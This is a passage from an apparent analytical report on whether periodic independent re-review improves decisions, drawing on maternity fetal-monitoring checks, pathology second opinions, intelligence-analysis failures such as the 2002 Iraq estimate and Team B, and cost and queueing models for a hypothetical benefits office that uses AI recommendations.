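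There is little research on whether these checks work. Hyslop-Peart (2026), in *'Fresh Eyes' in maternity care*, writes that national guidance doesn't settle who may carry them out, when in the hour they should happen, how to keep them objective or what to do when clinicians disagree. Hospital trusts have written their own rules, which differ. Hyslop-Peart, a specialist midwife in Manchester, is surveying staff and women across the UK. The survey should show how units carry out the checks and how people experience them, but it can't establish whether the checks prevent harm.

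NICE (2022), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, didn't fill this gap when it updated its fetal monitoring guideline. It reviewed the evidence only on fetal blood sampling, a test of the baby's blood during labour.

One local rule shows how hard it is to keep a reviewer independent. NHS Scotland's *Newly Qualified Midwife (NQM)/Early Career Midwife (ECM) Support for CTG Reviews* forbids newly qualified and early-career midwives to review each other's traces. It recommends that the "buddy" midwife who reviews the trace also get a spoken update on the case every four hours. This is good support for an inexperienced colleague, but by the second or third update, the buddy has heard much of the same account as the midwife she is checking and may have started to share that midwife's view of the case.

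The traces are also hard to interpret. *Interobserver agreement among midwives in cardiotocography interpretation* describes agreement between readers as poor to moderate at best. *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals* adds that the same person may read the same trace differently at different times. A fresh-eyes check will therefore produce many disagreements. Some will reveal a mistake in the first reading, and others will result from a mistake in the second. The lack of a national rule for disagreements is a serious gap because staff have to decide what to do while the labour continues.

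Even a correct second reading helps only if someone acts on it. THIS Institute's *Why is safety in intrapartum electronic fetal monitoring so hard?* suggests that attempts to make monitoring safer may have focused too much on individual training and too little on the wider system. A trial of fresh eyes checks would need to record whether the second reader spotted the problem and what happened after each disagreement. Since many units already use these checks, researchers could compare the usual version with one in which the second clinician reads the trace before hearing the first clinician's opinion.

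### Why a changed diagnosis may not be a better one

Specialist hospitals often publish how frequently they change another hospital's diagnosis. *The Value of a Second Opinion for Breast Cancer Patients* (Garcia, Spruill and colleagues, 2018) describes a large example from the University of Iowa, where second reviews of 5,629 cases led to major disagreements in 2.3%. A disagreement was major if it required a change in the patient's care. The 2.3% is not necessarily the share of diagnoses that the reviews corrected.

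But the hospital would report the same 2.3%, or about 129 cases, however often the second opinion was right. If it was always right, the reviews corrected about 129 errors. If it was right 70% of the time, they corrected about 90 errors and introduced about 39, a net gain of 51. If it was right half the time, they introduced as many errors as they corrected.

Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that studies like these have no "gold standard" for deciding which opinion was correct. Specialists may well deserve the benefit of the doubt, as the dermatopathologists did in the skin biopsy simulation, but that simulation checked their diagnoses against a separate reference. Researchers who only count changed diagnoses are assuming that the second doctor was better.

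The patients in referral studies are also unusual. People are more likely to seek a second opinion, and their doctors are more likely to refer them, when a case is serious or the first diagnosis seems doubtful. The Iowa hospital reviewed referred cases as a matter of policy, so nobody had to pick out the suspicious ones after they arrived, but the policy did not affect which patients were referred.

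Differences between patients may help explain why the published rates vary so much. In Garcia and colleagues' own study, 43% of the 70 breast cancer patients who came to a cancer centre in South Carolina for a second opinion had their diagnosis changed. Only six of the 70 had received their first opinion at another academic medical centre. *Pathology re-review as an essential component of breast cancer management* (Kleer, 2010) discusses a Canadian study in which 10 of 93 cases (11%) had a change that mattered for treatment, and gives a range of 1.4% to 29% for earlier studies. A benefits office can't use any of these rates to predict how many of its own claims are wrong.

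Part of the South Carolina result is more convincing because new biopsies confirmed additional cancers in sixteen patients, so those findings didn't depend on trusting one doctor's opinion over another's. However, the centre found these cancers by ordering further scans and biopsies. This supports collecting new information, like the re-reviewer who asks for February's bank statement, but is little evidence about whether a fresh reading of the same file helps. The study also had no comparison group, so some of these cancers might have been found anyway.

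### Who decides what counts as an error

Even a randomised trial needs a way to decide which answers are wrong, and the choice can change the result. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) demonstrate this for over-reliance on AI in a preprint, *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students without medical training to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with an AI system, four weeks apart. The AI system was right on 35 of the 50, according to the labels in the public database that supplied the X-rays.

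Baltay and colleagues then had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists label the images again without seeing the original labels or the AI system's answers. This panel judged 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to classify as healthy or arthritic. The table gives over-reliance as a share of all AI-aided decisions, including those in which the AI system was right.

| Labels used to score the students | Images | Measured over-reliance |
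|---|---|---|
| Original | All 50 | 15.6% |
| Original | 27 clear ones | 11.4% |
| Panel's | 27 clear ones | 7.8% |

The students' decisions are the same in every row, and only the scoring differs. The first drop came from leaving out the unclear images. The second came from new labels on just five images, which the database had labeled healthy and the panel judged arthritic. The AI system had classified three of them as arthritic, so 101 decisions to accept its answer no longer counted as over-reliance. It had classified the other two as healthy, so 51 decisions that had counted as good use of AI became over-reliance. The net drop was 50 of 1,377 decisions, or 3.6 percentage points.

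The panel's labels aren't necessarily right either. Its three members agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on the full five-grade scale (a kappa of 0.181, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and Baltay and colleagues don't claim that the panel was closer to the truth. The results also depend on how the unclear images are counted. Students accepted a wrong AI answer in 354 of 2,550 decisions (13.9%) if those images all count as healthy, and in 533 (20.9%) if they all count as arthritic. The same panel's labels can therefore support an estimate of 7.8% or 20.9%.

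The choice of labels also affected how useful the AI system appeared. It raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the original labels. Accuracy on the clear images rose from 78.4% to 80.8% when scored against the panel's labels, a change that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the gain under the original labels was on the unclear images. The AI system had learned from labels in the same database, and it moved students towards the database's answers on these images.

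The students were beginners and the AI system was deliberately mediocre, so these percentages won't apply to caseworkers. The scoring problem will still arise wherever an office assumes its own records are correct, as in the audit that would pass the misread payslip. If the office judges re-reviewers by those records, it will reward them for repeating old mistakes. A test set of freshly judged claims would avoid this, but it would need a separate category for claims that remain unclear.

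### How much each design proves

The studies below are ranked only by how much they help determine whether periodic re-review improves decisions. A low-ranked study can still answer its own question well.

| Rank | Design | Random comparison with no second opinion? | Repeated checks on one case? | Who or what determined the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CHARMED | Yes | Yes, within a day | Experts unaware of the period |
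| 2 | Caesarean trial | Yes | No | Counts of operations and complications |
| 3 | Reading-order trial | No, all women had two readers | No | Follow-up tests, including biopsies |
| 4 | Referral studies | No | No | Mostly the second doctor's opinion |
| 5 | Fresh-eyes checks | No trial found | Yes, during labour | No measured effect yet |

CHARMED ranks first, slightly ahead of the caesarean trial, because it combined a randomized comparison with scheduled checks. The caesarean trial was far larger and measured what happened to patients, but it tested a second opinion on only one decision per birth, and only when a doctor planned a caesarean.

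The breast-biopsy simulation ranks just below these two. It scored diagnoses with and without second opinions against a separate reference, but it couldn't capture how doctors behave when they expect a check. The reading-order trial, despite its size, and the comparisons of blinded and unblinded reading rank lower because they varied how the second reading was done. MASAI changed the number of second readings and the AI support at the same time.

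Referral studies can show that two doctors disagree, and sometimes that new tests find more disease, but not that re-review made diagnoses more accurate. Fresh-eyes checks are last in the table only because nobody seems to have measured their effect. They have the fixed intervals and repeated assessments that the other studies mostly lack, so a good trial of them could rank first.

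## Evidence from intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts often judge the same case for years. An analyst who follows another country's weapons programmes adds each new report to what her agency already believes, and her next assessment usually starts from the last one. Her work therefore resembles the monthly renewals more than most of medicine does. But it's harder to learn from, because the truth about a foreign government may come out decades later or never.

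Intelligence agencies call their methods for keeping judgements sound "analytic tradecraft". Analysts should separate what they know from what they believe, state their assumptions, consider other explanations, and let someone challenge a draft before policymakers read it. An independent re-review goes further than challenging a draft, because the re-reviewer must also return to the original reports.

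### Heuer's argument for starting again

Richards Heuer, who wrote for fellow CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, made an influential argument for periodic independent re-review. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he used laboratory psychology to argue that people fit new information into what they already believe. In one demonstration, a series of drawings changes gradually from a man into a woman. People who view the drawings in order, starting with the man, keep seeing a man well past the point where someone shown only one drawing would see a woman.

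In another experiment, closer to an analyst's work, researchers showed people blurred photographs and slowly brought them into focus. People who started with the blurriest version needed a clearer picture to recognise the subject than those who started with a less blurred one, and looking at the blur for longer made recognition harder still. Heuer thinks people form a first guess from very little information and then need much more to give it up. Analysts usually start on a problem early, when the evidence is worst, so someone who first sees it later may have an advantage. If the benefits claimant had sent in a payslip every month, a re-reviewer in July would see seven of them together, and only January's would include the bonus.

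For the same reason, he writes, an analyst new to a country may notice something that colleagues with ten years' experience have missed. He advises managers to support work that will "periodically re-examine key problems from the ground up". Otherwise analysts may explain away each new report separately, even when the reports together would change their minds. The American intelligence agencies found this pattern when they reviewed their own work from before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Analysts had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and hadn't systematically considered the accumulated evidence.

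Analysts who dismiss weak evidence one report at a time can miss a strong combined case. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that the established view is wrong. She then receives ten independent reports, each twice as likely to appear if the view is wrong as if it is right. One report raises the chance to about 2%, which she can reasonably ignore, but all ten raise it to about 91%. If she dismisses each report and returns to 1% before reading the next, she will never change her mind, even though no single dismissal looks careless.

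The argument is persuasive, but the experiments used pictures that people looked at briefly, and Heuer leaves open whether the results apply to analysts. He gives no figures for how often newcomers are right. He also recommends that analysts from other fields review drafts, because they are less absorbed in the subject and better at spotting assumptions. He bases this recommendation on past experience at the CIA.

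He says, however, that the unit that wrote a report should itself check its old judgements against what happened, even if that is somewhat less objective, so that the check doesn't become a search for someone to blame. This is a real objection to independent re-review, and his worry about blame seems justified, given that the Argentine loan officers hid bad news. But the fingerprint examiners were more likely to repeat their own errors than a colleague's. An office could get most of the benefits of both approaches by having an outsider find the error and the original team work out how it happened.

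### How the Iraq estimate was built

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgement, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons, according to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). President George W. Bush had set up the commission, chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to examine the failure.

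The chemical weapons judgement shows how analysts based one conclusion on another. They regarded a particular type of tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely because they saw such trucks, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. Largely because of that judgement, they concluded, without the earlier qualifications, that Iraq had resumed making chemical agents and had stockpiled as much as 500 tonnes, much of it in the past year.

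If each of the three steps was 70% likely to be right, assuming the one before it was right, the final conclusion would have about a 34% chance of being right on this evidence. A policymaker who read only that conclusion could not tell that it depended on the trucks. Analysts often have to build on earlier judgements, but they need to carry forward the doubts about those judgements into each new one.

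The way the agencies wrote the estimate made this harder. Work began by 12 September 2002, after senators asked for an estimate, and the agencies approved and printed the document on 1 October. To save time, the officials in charge started with wording from existing papers. Analysts from across the agencies had one all-day meeting to go through the draft. There was no time for outside experts to review it, and a senior official later said they would have agreed with it anyway. He may have been right, because outsiders who read the same reports and shared the same assumption could easily have made the same mistake.

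Analysts also explained away evidence against the assumption. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no biological weapons work at a suspected site, analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience. They tended to think that Iraqi sources who denied the weapons programmes were lying or didn't know, and they attributed the lack of clear evidence to Iraqi concealment. In the earlier model, this corresponds to *a* close to 1, because almost nothing the analysts learned could reduce the existing bias.

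The WMD Commission criticised the president's daily intelligence briefings for overstating the case that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes, through attention-grabbing headlines and repetition of questionable data. A policymaker could easily have mistaken the repetition for new evidence, as the caseworker did when the AI recommendation matched last month's decision.

The agencies could have challenged such assumptions with a red team, which attacks a plan or judgement from an opponent's point of view, or a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view. They used neither to question whether Iraq had active weapons programmes. The CIA did ask outside contractors to examine one disputed issue, whether Iraq wanted some aluminium tubes for enriching uranium or for artillery rockets. But the CIA's own conclusion was in dispute, and it supplied all the information the contractors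 received. The contractors heard from no other agency and finished in a day.

The estimate's main text also stated that Iraq probably intended its small unmanned aircraft to deliver biological weapons. Air Force analysts disagreed in a footnote, calling this possible but other missions more likely. Their view fitted the evidence better, but nobody with the power to settle the disagreement changed the main conclusion.

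Even a good re-review probably wouldn't have found that Iraq had no weapons. Most of what analysts knew for certain dated from before the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq hadn't fully accounted for its old stocks. A re-reviewer who traced the 500-tonne estimate back to the trucks could have shown that the agencies didn't know whether Iraq was making chemical weapons. That would still have been valuable, because the people deciding whether to go to war needed to know how uncertain the evidence was.

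The WMD Commission recommended that nobody accept an important assessment without "sharp questioning" about how analysts reached it and what else might be true. It gave this job largely to policymakers, who can demand answers but are rarely neutral. The commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, but Jack Davis, a CIA analyst, manager and teacher for half a century, thought policymakers' influence could be less direct. In an essay reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016), he notes that the drafters knew the president wanted a strong emphasis on the threat, and argues that such knowledge can affect analysts without their noticing. Questions from a policymaker who wants a particular answer could make this worse, so the questioner should ideally have no stake in the policy.

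AI systems could repeat the mistakes of 2002 much faster. If an agency asks a language model to draft a new assessment from twelve earlier ones, the model may combine their conclusions into fluent text and leave out the doubts. A reviewer who reads only the draft would have little chance of noticing the omission. She would need each important claim linked to the original report, with a note on how reliable the source was.

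### Who reviews, and what they can do about it

Governments have tried several ways of getting a fresh judgement on intelligence analysis. They differ in how independent the reviewers were of the original work and in what happened when the reviewers disagreed with it.

| Arrangement | Reviewer | When | Power over the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team B, United States | Outside experts | Once, in 1976 | Wrote a rival assessment |
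| Devil's-advocate unit, Israel | Officers in military intelligence | Continuously since the 1973 war | Can send dissenting papers to senior decision-makers |
| Robert Gates's reviews, CIA | Head of analysis and his staff | Before publication, 1982–86 | Could reject a draft |
| Rotation | The next analyst on the subject | At a change of post | Takes over the judgement |

Team B is the most famous of these. Some of President Ford's advisers thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat and proposed giving outsiders the same classified data that the agency's analysts had. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reports that William Colby, then the CIA's director, rejected the idea in 1975. His successor, George H. W. Bush, allowed it the following year. The historian Richard Pipes led the team on Soviet objectives, and the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives*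 (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz, later a deputy defence secretary, among those who attended.

The team had good access to the evidence and no need to defend the CIA's earlier work, but its sponsors hoped for a more pessimistic answer, which limited its independence in another way. A benefits office that suspected payments were too generous would have the same problem if it chose only re-reviewers known for reducing them. Their disagreements with the caseworkers would mainly reflect how the office had chosen them.

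Team B questioned an assumption that insiders might easily have left alone. According to the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, Team B accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or expecting Soviet leaders to think like Americans. It believed analysts had assumed that nuclear war so appalled both sides that they wanted above all to prevent it. This was a fair challenge, but it didn't show that Team B's own assumptions about Soviet leaders were any better.

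Assessments of the "Team B" exercise conflict. Three senators added separate views to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report, *The National Intelligence Estimates-A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability and Objectives*. In *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a 2004 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, Lawrence Korb blamed the "Team B" concept for the intelligence community's continuing problems. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the team's report, takes nearly the opposite view, suggesting that American analysts still make some of the errors the team criticised. One exercise with hand-picked reviewers can't settle the disagreement. That would take many exercises, with reviewers whom the agency chose without regard to their opinions.

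After failing to expect the 1973 attack by Egypt and Syria, Israel's military intelligence service created a permanent unit to argue against the service's prevailing assessments. The unit can send its papers directly to senior decision-makers, so a dissenting officer doesn't need the agreement of the analysts she is criticising. The unit still existed when Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 took the service by surprise. The surprise alone doesn't show whether the unit shared the prevailing view or objected without changing what commanders did. Reviewers who make different errors would address the first problem, but the second requires a better way of acting on their objections.

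Gates had more power than either group. As head of CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986, he reviewed nearly all the analysts' papers before publication and sent many back. In an introduction to Heuer's book, Davis recalls that the standard rose from "looks good to me" to "show me your evidence". Analysts and their managers took more care to avoid rejection, which fits the evidence that people work differently when they expect a well-informed check. They also wasted effort because Gates gave them few guidelines for meeting his standards.

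Gates's successors ended the reviews. When Douglas MacEachin took over in 1993, he read many papers that the CIA had already published. He concluded that about a third of those meant to help policymakers contained no discernible argument for their judgements, and that another third argued badly. This suggests that whatever analysts learned from Gates's reviews wasn't enough to keep standards high seven years later, though it doesn't prove that standards had fallen, because there is no similar count from his time. A powerful reviewer can also impose his own mistakes, and some critics accused Gates of bending analysis to suit policy, which he denied.

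Sometimes the fresh reviewer was right but deferred to specialists. Before the 1973 war, the official who chaired the American agencies' warning committee was twice ready to raise the alarm. Both times he consulted the CIA's Middle East specialists and accepted their view that war was unlikely. He later explained that he covered the whole world and they were the experts. Davis calls this the paradox of expertise. Specialists know the normal pattern so well that they are usually right but slow to recognise an exception. Under staged disclosure, the official would at least have recorded his own judgement before the specialists changed his mind.

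The specialists had a similar problem with their own warning signs. Their supervisor told Davis a decade later that they had decided not to panic until they saw one particular development. When it happened, they waited for a second and then a third, and by then the war had started. A trigger is therefore of little use if the first decision-maker can move it. The office should set the trigger in advance, and the case should go to a re-reviewer automatically when it is met.

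Colleagues can also edit out disagreement while agreeing on a text. Several months before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, a CIA analyst drafted a paper arguing that German reunification had become a serious possibility. His colleagues each asked for small changes to correct what they saw as exaggerations. A senior reviewer then removed almost all of the argument from the main conclusions. None of them acted in bad faith, and Davis thinks such consultation usually improves a paper. It works badly for a re-review, because a re-reviewer who needs everyone's consent will end up close to the judgement she was supposed to check. It would be better to send her original version to the arbitrator.

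Analysts also use devil's advocacy and similar exercises, known together as challenge analysis, after reaching a strong consensus. Strong consensus is a sensible trigger for review because a rule based on doubt would miss confident, shared errors. According to Davis, analysts usually keep their original judgement after a challenge, although they sometimes change their confidence or look for different information. Most of the judgements may have been sound, or the challenges may have been too weak, and nobody can tell which without knowing how the judgements turned out.

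Rotation may not supply the newcomer whom Heuer describes, because a new analyst normally begins by reading her predecessor's assessments. She is new to the subject but still starts from the old conclusions, and she lacks the experience to recognise when something is unusual. The loan officers in Argentina remain better evidence for rotation than anything in these accounts, and much of their improvement came before the successor arrived. An agency that rotates analysts could at least ask each newcomer to write a short judgement from the original reports during her first weeks, before she reads past assessments.

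### Experiments on methods and dissent

An agency could also leave the case with the same analyst and give her a better method. The best known is Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations and compares each piece of evidence with each explanation. She then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

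The misread payslip shows why this could help. The January payslip fits a monthly increase in the claimant's earnings and a one-off bonus equally well. A caseworker who looks for support for the recorded figure will find it. If she compares both explanations, she will see that she needs February's payslip to tell which is right. However, she has to think of the second explanation first, and the method doesn't ensure that she will.

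Controlled tests have been discouraging. In an experiment published in 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or work without it on a problem with a known statistical answer. Those who had learned the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent. Martha Whitesmith also found no clear protection against that bias when she tested the version taught to British analysts.

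A 2018 paper by Mandel and colleagues offers more useful evidence on re-review. Analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than untrained colleagues from the same intake. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, and averaged the results across analysts. These two steps reduced the average error by 61%. The analysts had worked separately, so the averaging had some of the advantages of a blind second opinion. But no analyst reviewed another's case, and part of the gain came from making the probabilities add up correctly.

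In a small 2016 study, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined real intelligence reports. Those that used structured techniques, such as Heuer's method, tended to cover a wider range of outcomes. That is a worthwhile improvement, but a report can cover many outcomes and still favour the wrong one.

Devil's advocates may not hold the position they argue. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions. Perhaps people find it easier to dismiss an objection if they know the speaker has to make it.

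All these experiments tested a method or a role. None gave a completed case to someone who hadn't worked on it and then measured whether the new judgement was more accurate. Unlike a devil's advocate, a re-reviewer doesn't have to disagree. If she judges the claim from the original documents and reaches a different answer, her dissent is sincere, and Nemeth's result gives some reason to expect the caseworker to take it more seriously than a devil's advocate's. The result also suggests that people might soon stop paying attention to an AI system instructed to argue against every recommendation.

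### Why famous failures prove little

Most of the evidence in this field comes from disasters, and a list of disasters can make almost any missing safeguard look important. Suppose an agency writes 1,000 assessments, 50 of which turn out to be wrong, and outsiders review one in ten. If the reviews made no difference, 45 of the 50 wrong assessments and 855 of the 950 correct ones would have had no outside review, which is 90% of each group. Because nobody investigates correct assessments, an inquiry would find only the 45 unreviewed failures and might wrongly blame the lack of review.

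Fritz Ermarth, a former chairman of the council that produces the national estimates, wrote the foreword to *Curing Analytic Pathologies* (Cooper, 2005), a study published by the CIA. He writes that there was no adequate collection of case studies covering both successes and failures. The stories about 1973 have the same weakness. The chairman of the warning committee was right to worry about Egypt and Syria, but we don't know how often he worried about wars that never came. If he was usually wrong, deferring to the specialists was a reasonable habit, even though it failed in 1973.

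Hindsight is another problem, because people who know what happened overestimate how predictable it was. Heuer describes experiments in which people who knew the answer couldn't make estimates as if they didn't, even when researchers had warned them about the bias and asked them to compensate. The WMD Commission called hindsight an "occupational hazard" for inquiries like its own. After 2003, the tanker trucks looked like absurdly weak evidence, but relying on them might have looked like good detective work if searchers had found 500 tonnes of chemical weapons.

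Heuer suggests that investigators ask whether the opposite outcome would also have seemed predictable from the information available at the time. The question is useful, but it requires people who know the outcome to imagine that they don't. Collecting the judgements before the outcome is known would be safer. An agency could take 200 AI-assisted assessments of questions that will have clear answers within a year, such as whether a government will hold an election on time. It could send a random half to analysts who see the original reports but neither the AI draft nor the first conclusion. A year later, it could compare the accuracy of the final judgements in the two groups, including all the cases where nothing went wrong.

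## What re-review costs in money and delay

Even if re-review improves decisions, a benefits office has to decide how much to pay for. It pays for every re-review, including the majority that confirm the original decision. If it orders too few, errors last longer. If it orders more than its re-reviewers can handle, claims wait in a queue or the re-reviewers start to skim.

### The best interval

Suppose each re-review costs the office $40, mostly in staff time. Each claim has a 1% chance per month of picking up a new error, so about ten new errors appear among the 1,000 claims every month. An undetected error does $200 of harm a month on average, more than the $60 missing from the claimant's payment, because some errors are larger and a shortfall can lead to debt or late rent.

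Let *c* be the cost of a re-review, *λ* the monthly rate of new errors per claim, *h* the monthly harm of an undetected error, and *T* the number of months between re-reviews. In *T* months, a claim picks up *λT* errors on average, and each lasts about *T*/2 months before the next re-review. Spread over the interval, the total cost of a claim is:

cost per month = *c* / *T* + *λhT* / 2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, at *T* = √(2*c* / (*λh*)). The office's figures give *T* = √40, or about 6.3 months.

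| Months between re-reviews | 1 | 3 | 6.3 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reviews, per claim per month | $40.0 | $13.3 | $6.3 | $3.3 | $1.7 |
| Harm from undetected errors | $1.0 | $3.0 | $6.3 | $12.0 | $24.0 |
| Total | $41.0 | $16.3 | $12.6 | $15.3 | $25.7 |

Across all 1,000 claims, the annual schedule from earlier sections would cost about $2,700 a month more than the best schedule. If every error did only $60 of harm a month, the best interval would be 11.5 months, and the annual schedule would be nearly ideal.

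The office won't know *λ* or *h* precisely, but rough estimates are enough. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by 25%. Because the best interval depends on the square root of the error rate, the office would have to misjudge that rate by a factor of four to choose an interval that far off.

Engineers worked out schedules like this for machines whose failures only an inspection can reveal. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes the standard problem, in which the operator pays for each inspection and for every hour of undetected failure. An earlier method by Barlow and colleagues for calculating the best inspection dates involved trial and error. Keller simplified the problem in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* by replacing the list of dates with a rate of inspection. In Kaio and Osaki's version, the best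 rate at any moment is √(*λh* / (2*c*)), which gives the office's formula when *λ* is constant.

Their version also covers an error rate that changes. If a new release of the AI system made errors four times as common, the office should re-review twice as often, about every 3.2 months, until the rate came down. In a worked example, Kaio and Osaki compared three approximate methods with the exact one and found that each cost less than 0.5% more. They advise using whichever method is convenient.

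The formula assumes that errors are rare enough that a claim seldom has two at once, and that each error lasts until a re-reviewer finds it. The second assumption is too pessimistic if caseworkers catch some errors themselves. With the one-in-ten chance per renewal from the payslip example, the best interval lengthens from 6.3 to about 8.4 months, because re-review is no longer the only way errors are found. Claimants who notice a shortfall and complain have a similar effect. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* deals with this kind of problem, in which failures become apparent after a while if no inspection finds them first.

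### When the re-reviewer misses errors

The calculation also assumes that the re-reviewer catches every error. If she catches only 60%, the effect on the best interval depends on whether she would miss the same errors again.

If each re-review has an independent 60% chance of catching an error, catching it takes 1/0.6 re-reviews on average, or about 1.7. The first comes half an interval after the error begins, on average, and each later one comes a full interval after the one before. The error therefore lasts *T*(1/0.6 − 1/2) on average, or about 1.17*T* instead of 0.5*T*. The best interval shortens to 4.1 months, since the next re-review has a good chance of catching what the last one missed.

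If re-reviewers miss the same 40% of errors every time, re-reviewing more often won't find them. Re-review helps only with the other 60%, so the office gets less for its $40 and the best interval between re-reviews lengthens to 8.2 months. Re-review would also never catch four of the new errors made each month, so after a year there would be 48 of them, doing $9,600 of harm a month.

An office that doesn't know whether its misses are independent or always the same could reasonably choose a six-month interval. If they are independent, that costs about 7% more than the best interval. If they are always the same, it adds about 5% to the costs that the interval can affect.

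If re-review misses some errors permanently, the office needs a better re-review. Suppose that asking claimants for a bank statement raised the cost of a re-review from $40 to $60 and the share of errors caught from 60% to 90%. The best interval would still be 8.2 months, and the office would spend about $2,450 more a month. In return, it would catch three errors a month that would otherwise be permanent. Catching each month's three would prevent about $4,800 of harm in their first year, even allowing for the four months it takes on average to find them. The bank statement would be worth the money, though this calculation leaves out the trouble it causes claimants.

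Kaio and Osaki also consider inspectors who miss failures. In their model, every check has the same chance of missing a failure, however many earlier checks have missed it. The best plan has a longer wait before the first check than between later ones, because a machine that has passed a check may already have failed. In one example with a 10% chance of a miss and no false alarms, the first check comes after 15.1 units of time and the rest every 13.4. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for checks that are fallible and take time. The skin biopsy results suggest that an office shouldn't assume misses are independent, since pathologists who worked separately often made the same mistake.

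### A second opinion can pay for itself

Few studies measure what second opinions cost. Sessions in CHARMED took about nine minutes, and AI triage in MASAI reduced readings by 44%, but these figures measure staff workload rather than cost. A wrong diagnosis also costs money later, through unnecessary or delayed treatment.

*Second opinion strategies in breast pathology* (Tosteson, Yang and colleagues, 2017) estimated these later costs for the United States. It used the diagnoses of the 115 pathologists from the breast biopsy simulation to compare nine rules for second opinions, and projected the cost of care over the following year. Without second opinions, 92.2% of biopsies got the right diagnosis, a much higher share than in the simulation, which over-represented difficult cases.

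Second opinions on every biopsy raised accuracy to 95.1% and gave the lowest rate of under-treatment, 2.6%. The cheapest rule required a second opinion only when the first pathologist had found atypia, DCIS or invasive cancer. It reduced over-treatment from 4.7% to 1.8% and the projected cost of care from $6.049 billion to $5.907 billion. The saving of $142 million is only about 2.3%, but it is what remained after covering the cost of the second opinions.

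The cheapest rule saves money partly by sparing women unnecessary treatment, but like other one-directional triggers, it misses cancers that the first pathologist called benign. Treatment for those cancers may begin after the one-year analysis period ends, so the analysis probably makes the rule look better than it is.

The figures are projections from a test, and no health system has shown that it saved this amount. Hospitals also have to find the second pathologist. *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer* lists suggested reasons why routine second review is applied unevenly: workload, cost, doubts about the value of reviews and fear of delaying treatment. Piepkorn and colleagues consider it unfeasible to get a second opinion on every skin biopsy, because American doctors take millions of them each year.

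### Why a busy re-reviewer causes long delays

The interval formula treats a re-review as instantaneous, but claims may have to wait for one. Suppose that claims reach a single re-reviewer at random times, that some take longer than others, and that she can finish ten a day on average. A standard result from the mathematics of queues gives the average time from a claim's arrival to its completion:

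time to completion = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

When eight claims arrive a day, each takes half a day on average to finish. At 9.5 a day, a 19% increase, the average quadruples to two days, although the work itself still takes a tenth of a day. At 9.9 the average is ten days, and at ten or more the backlog grows without limit.

The delay rises so steeply because the re-reviewer can't save idle time for later. If no claims arrive on Monday morning, she can't use that morning for the claims that arrive together on Thursday. With eight arrivals a day she has enough slack to catch up, but with 9.5 she has very little. Being idle for a fifth of the week keeps the queue short, though a manager who sees it may think the office has hired too many people.

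With 21 working days in a month, re-reviewing every claim at the best interval of 6.3 months means about 7.5 re-reviews a day, which one person can manage. The 200 re-reviews a month in the earlier threshold example come to about 9.5 a day. A 4.1-month interval would mean 11.5 a day, so the office would need a second re-reviewer.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula to study how people check AI output. In this formula, the wait also depends on how much review time varies from case to case. If most claims took the re-reviewer minutes but a few took days of phone calls, the wait could easily be double what the simple formula gives for the same average review time.

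Occasional long repairs can lengthen a queue even when AI assistance shortens the average task. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes a person an hour without AI and an average of 0.85 hours with it. Most AI-assisted tasks need only a half-hour check, but some errors escape and come back as long repairs. With one task arriving every two hours on average, the wait before work starts rises from about 33 minutes without AI to 42 with it. Above roughly 0.76 arrivals an hour, the AI-assisted queue is shorter because the unassisted team is close to its limit. Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast delays in a real office.

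The benefits office can reduce delays because it can choose when to schedule re-reviews. It can spread them evenly over the year and review flagged claims first in busy weeks. Making a scheduled claim wait an extra week adds little to a six-month interval.

### Hold the decision or act first

While a case waits for re-review, the office has to choose whether to act on the first decision. It can wait until the re-review is finished, which also delays the correct decisions, or it can act immediately and leave people living with the wrong decisions until they are corrected.

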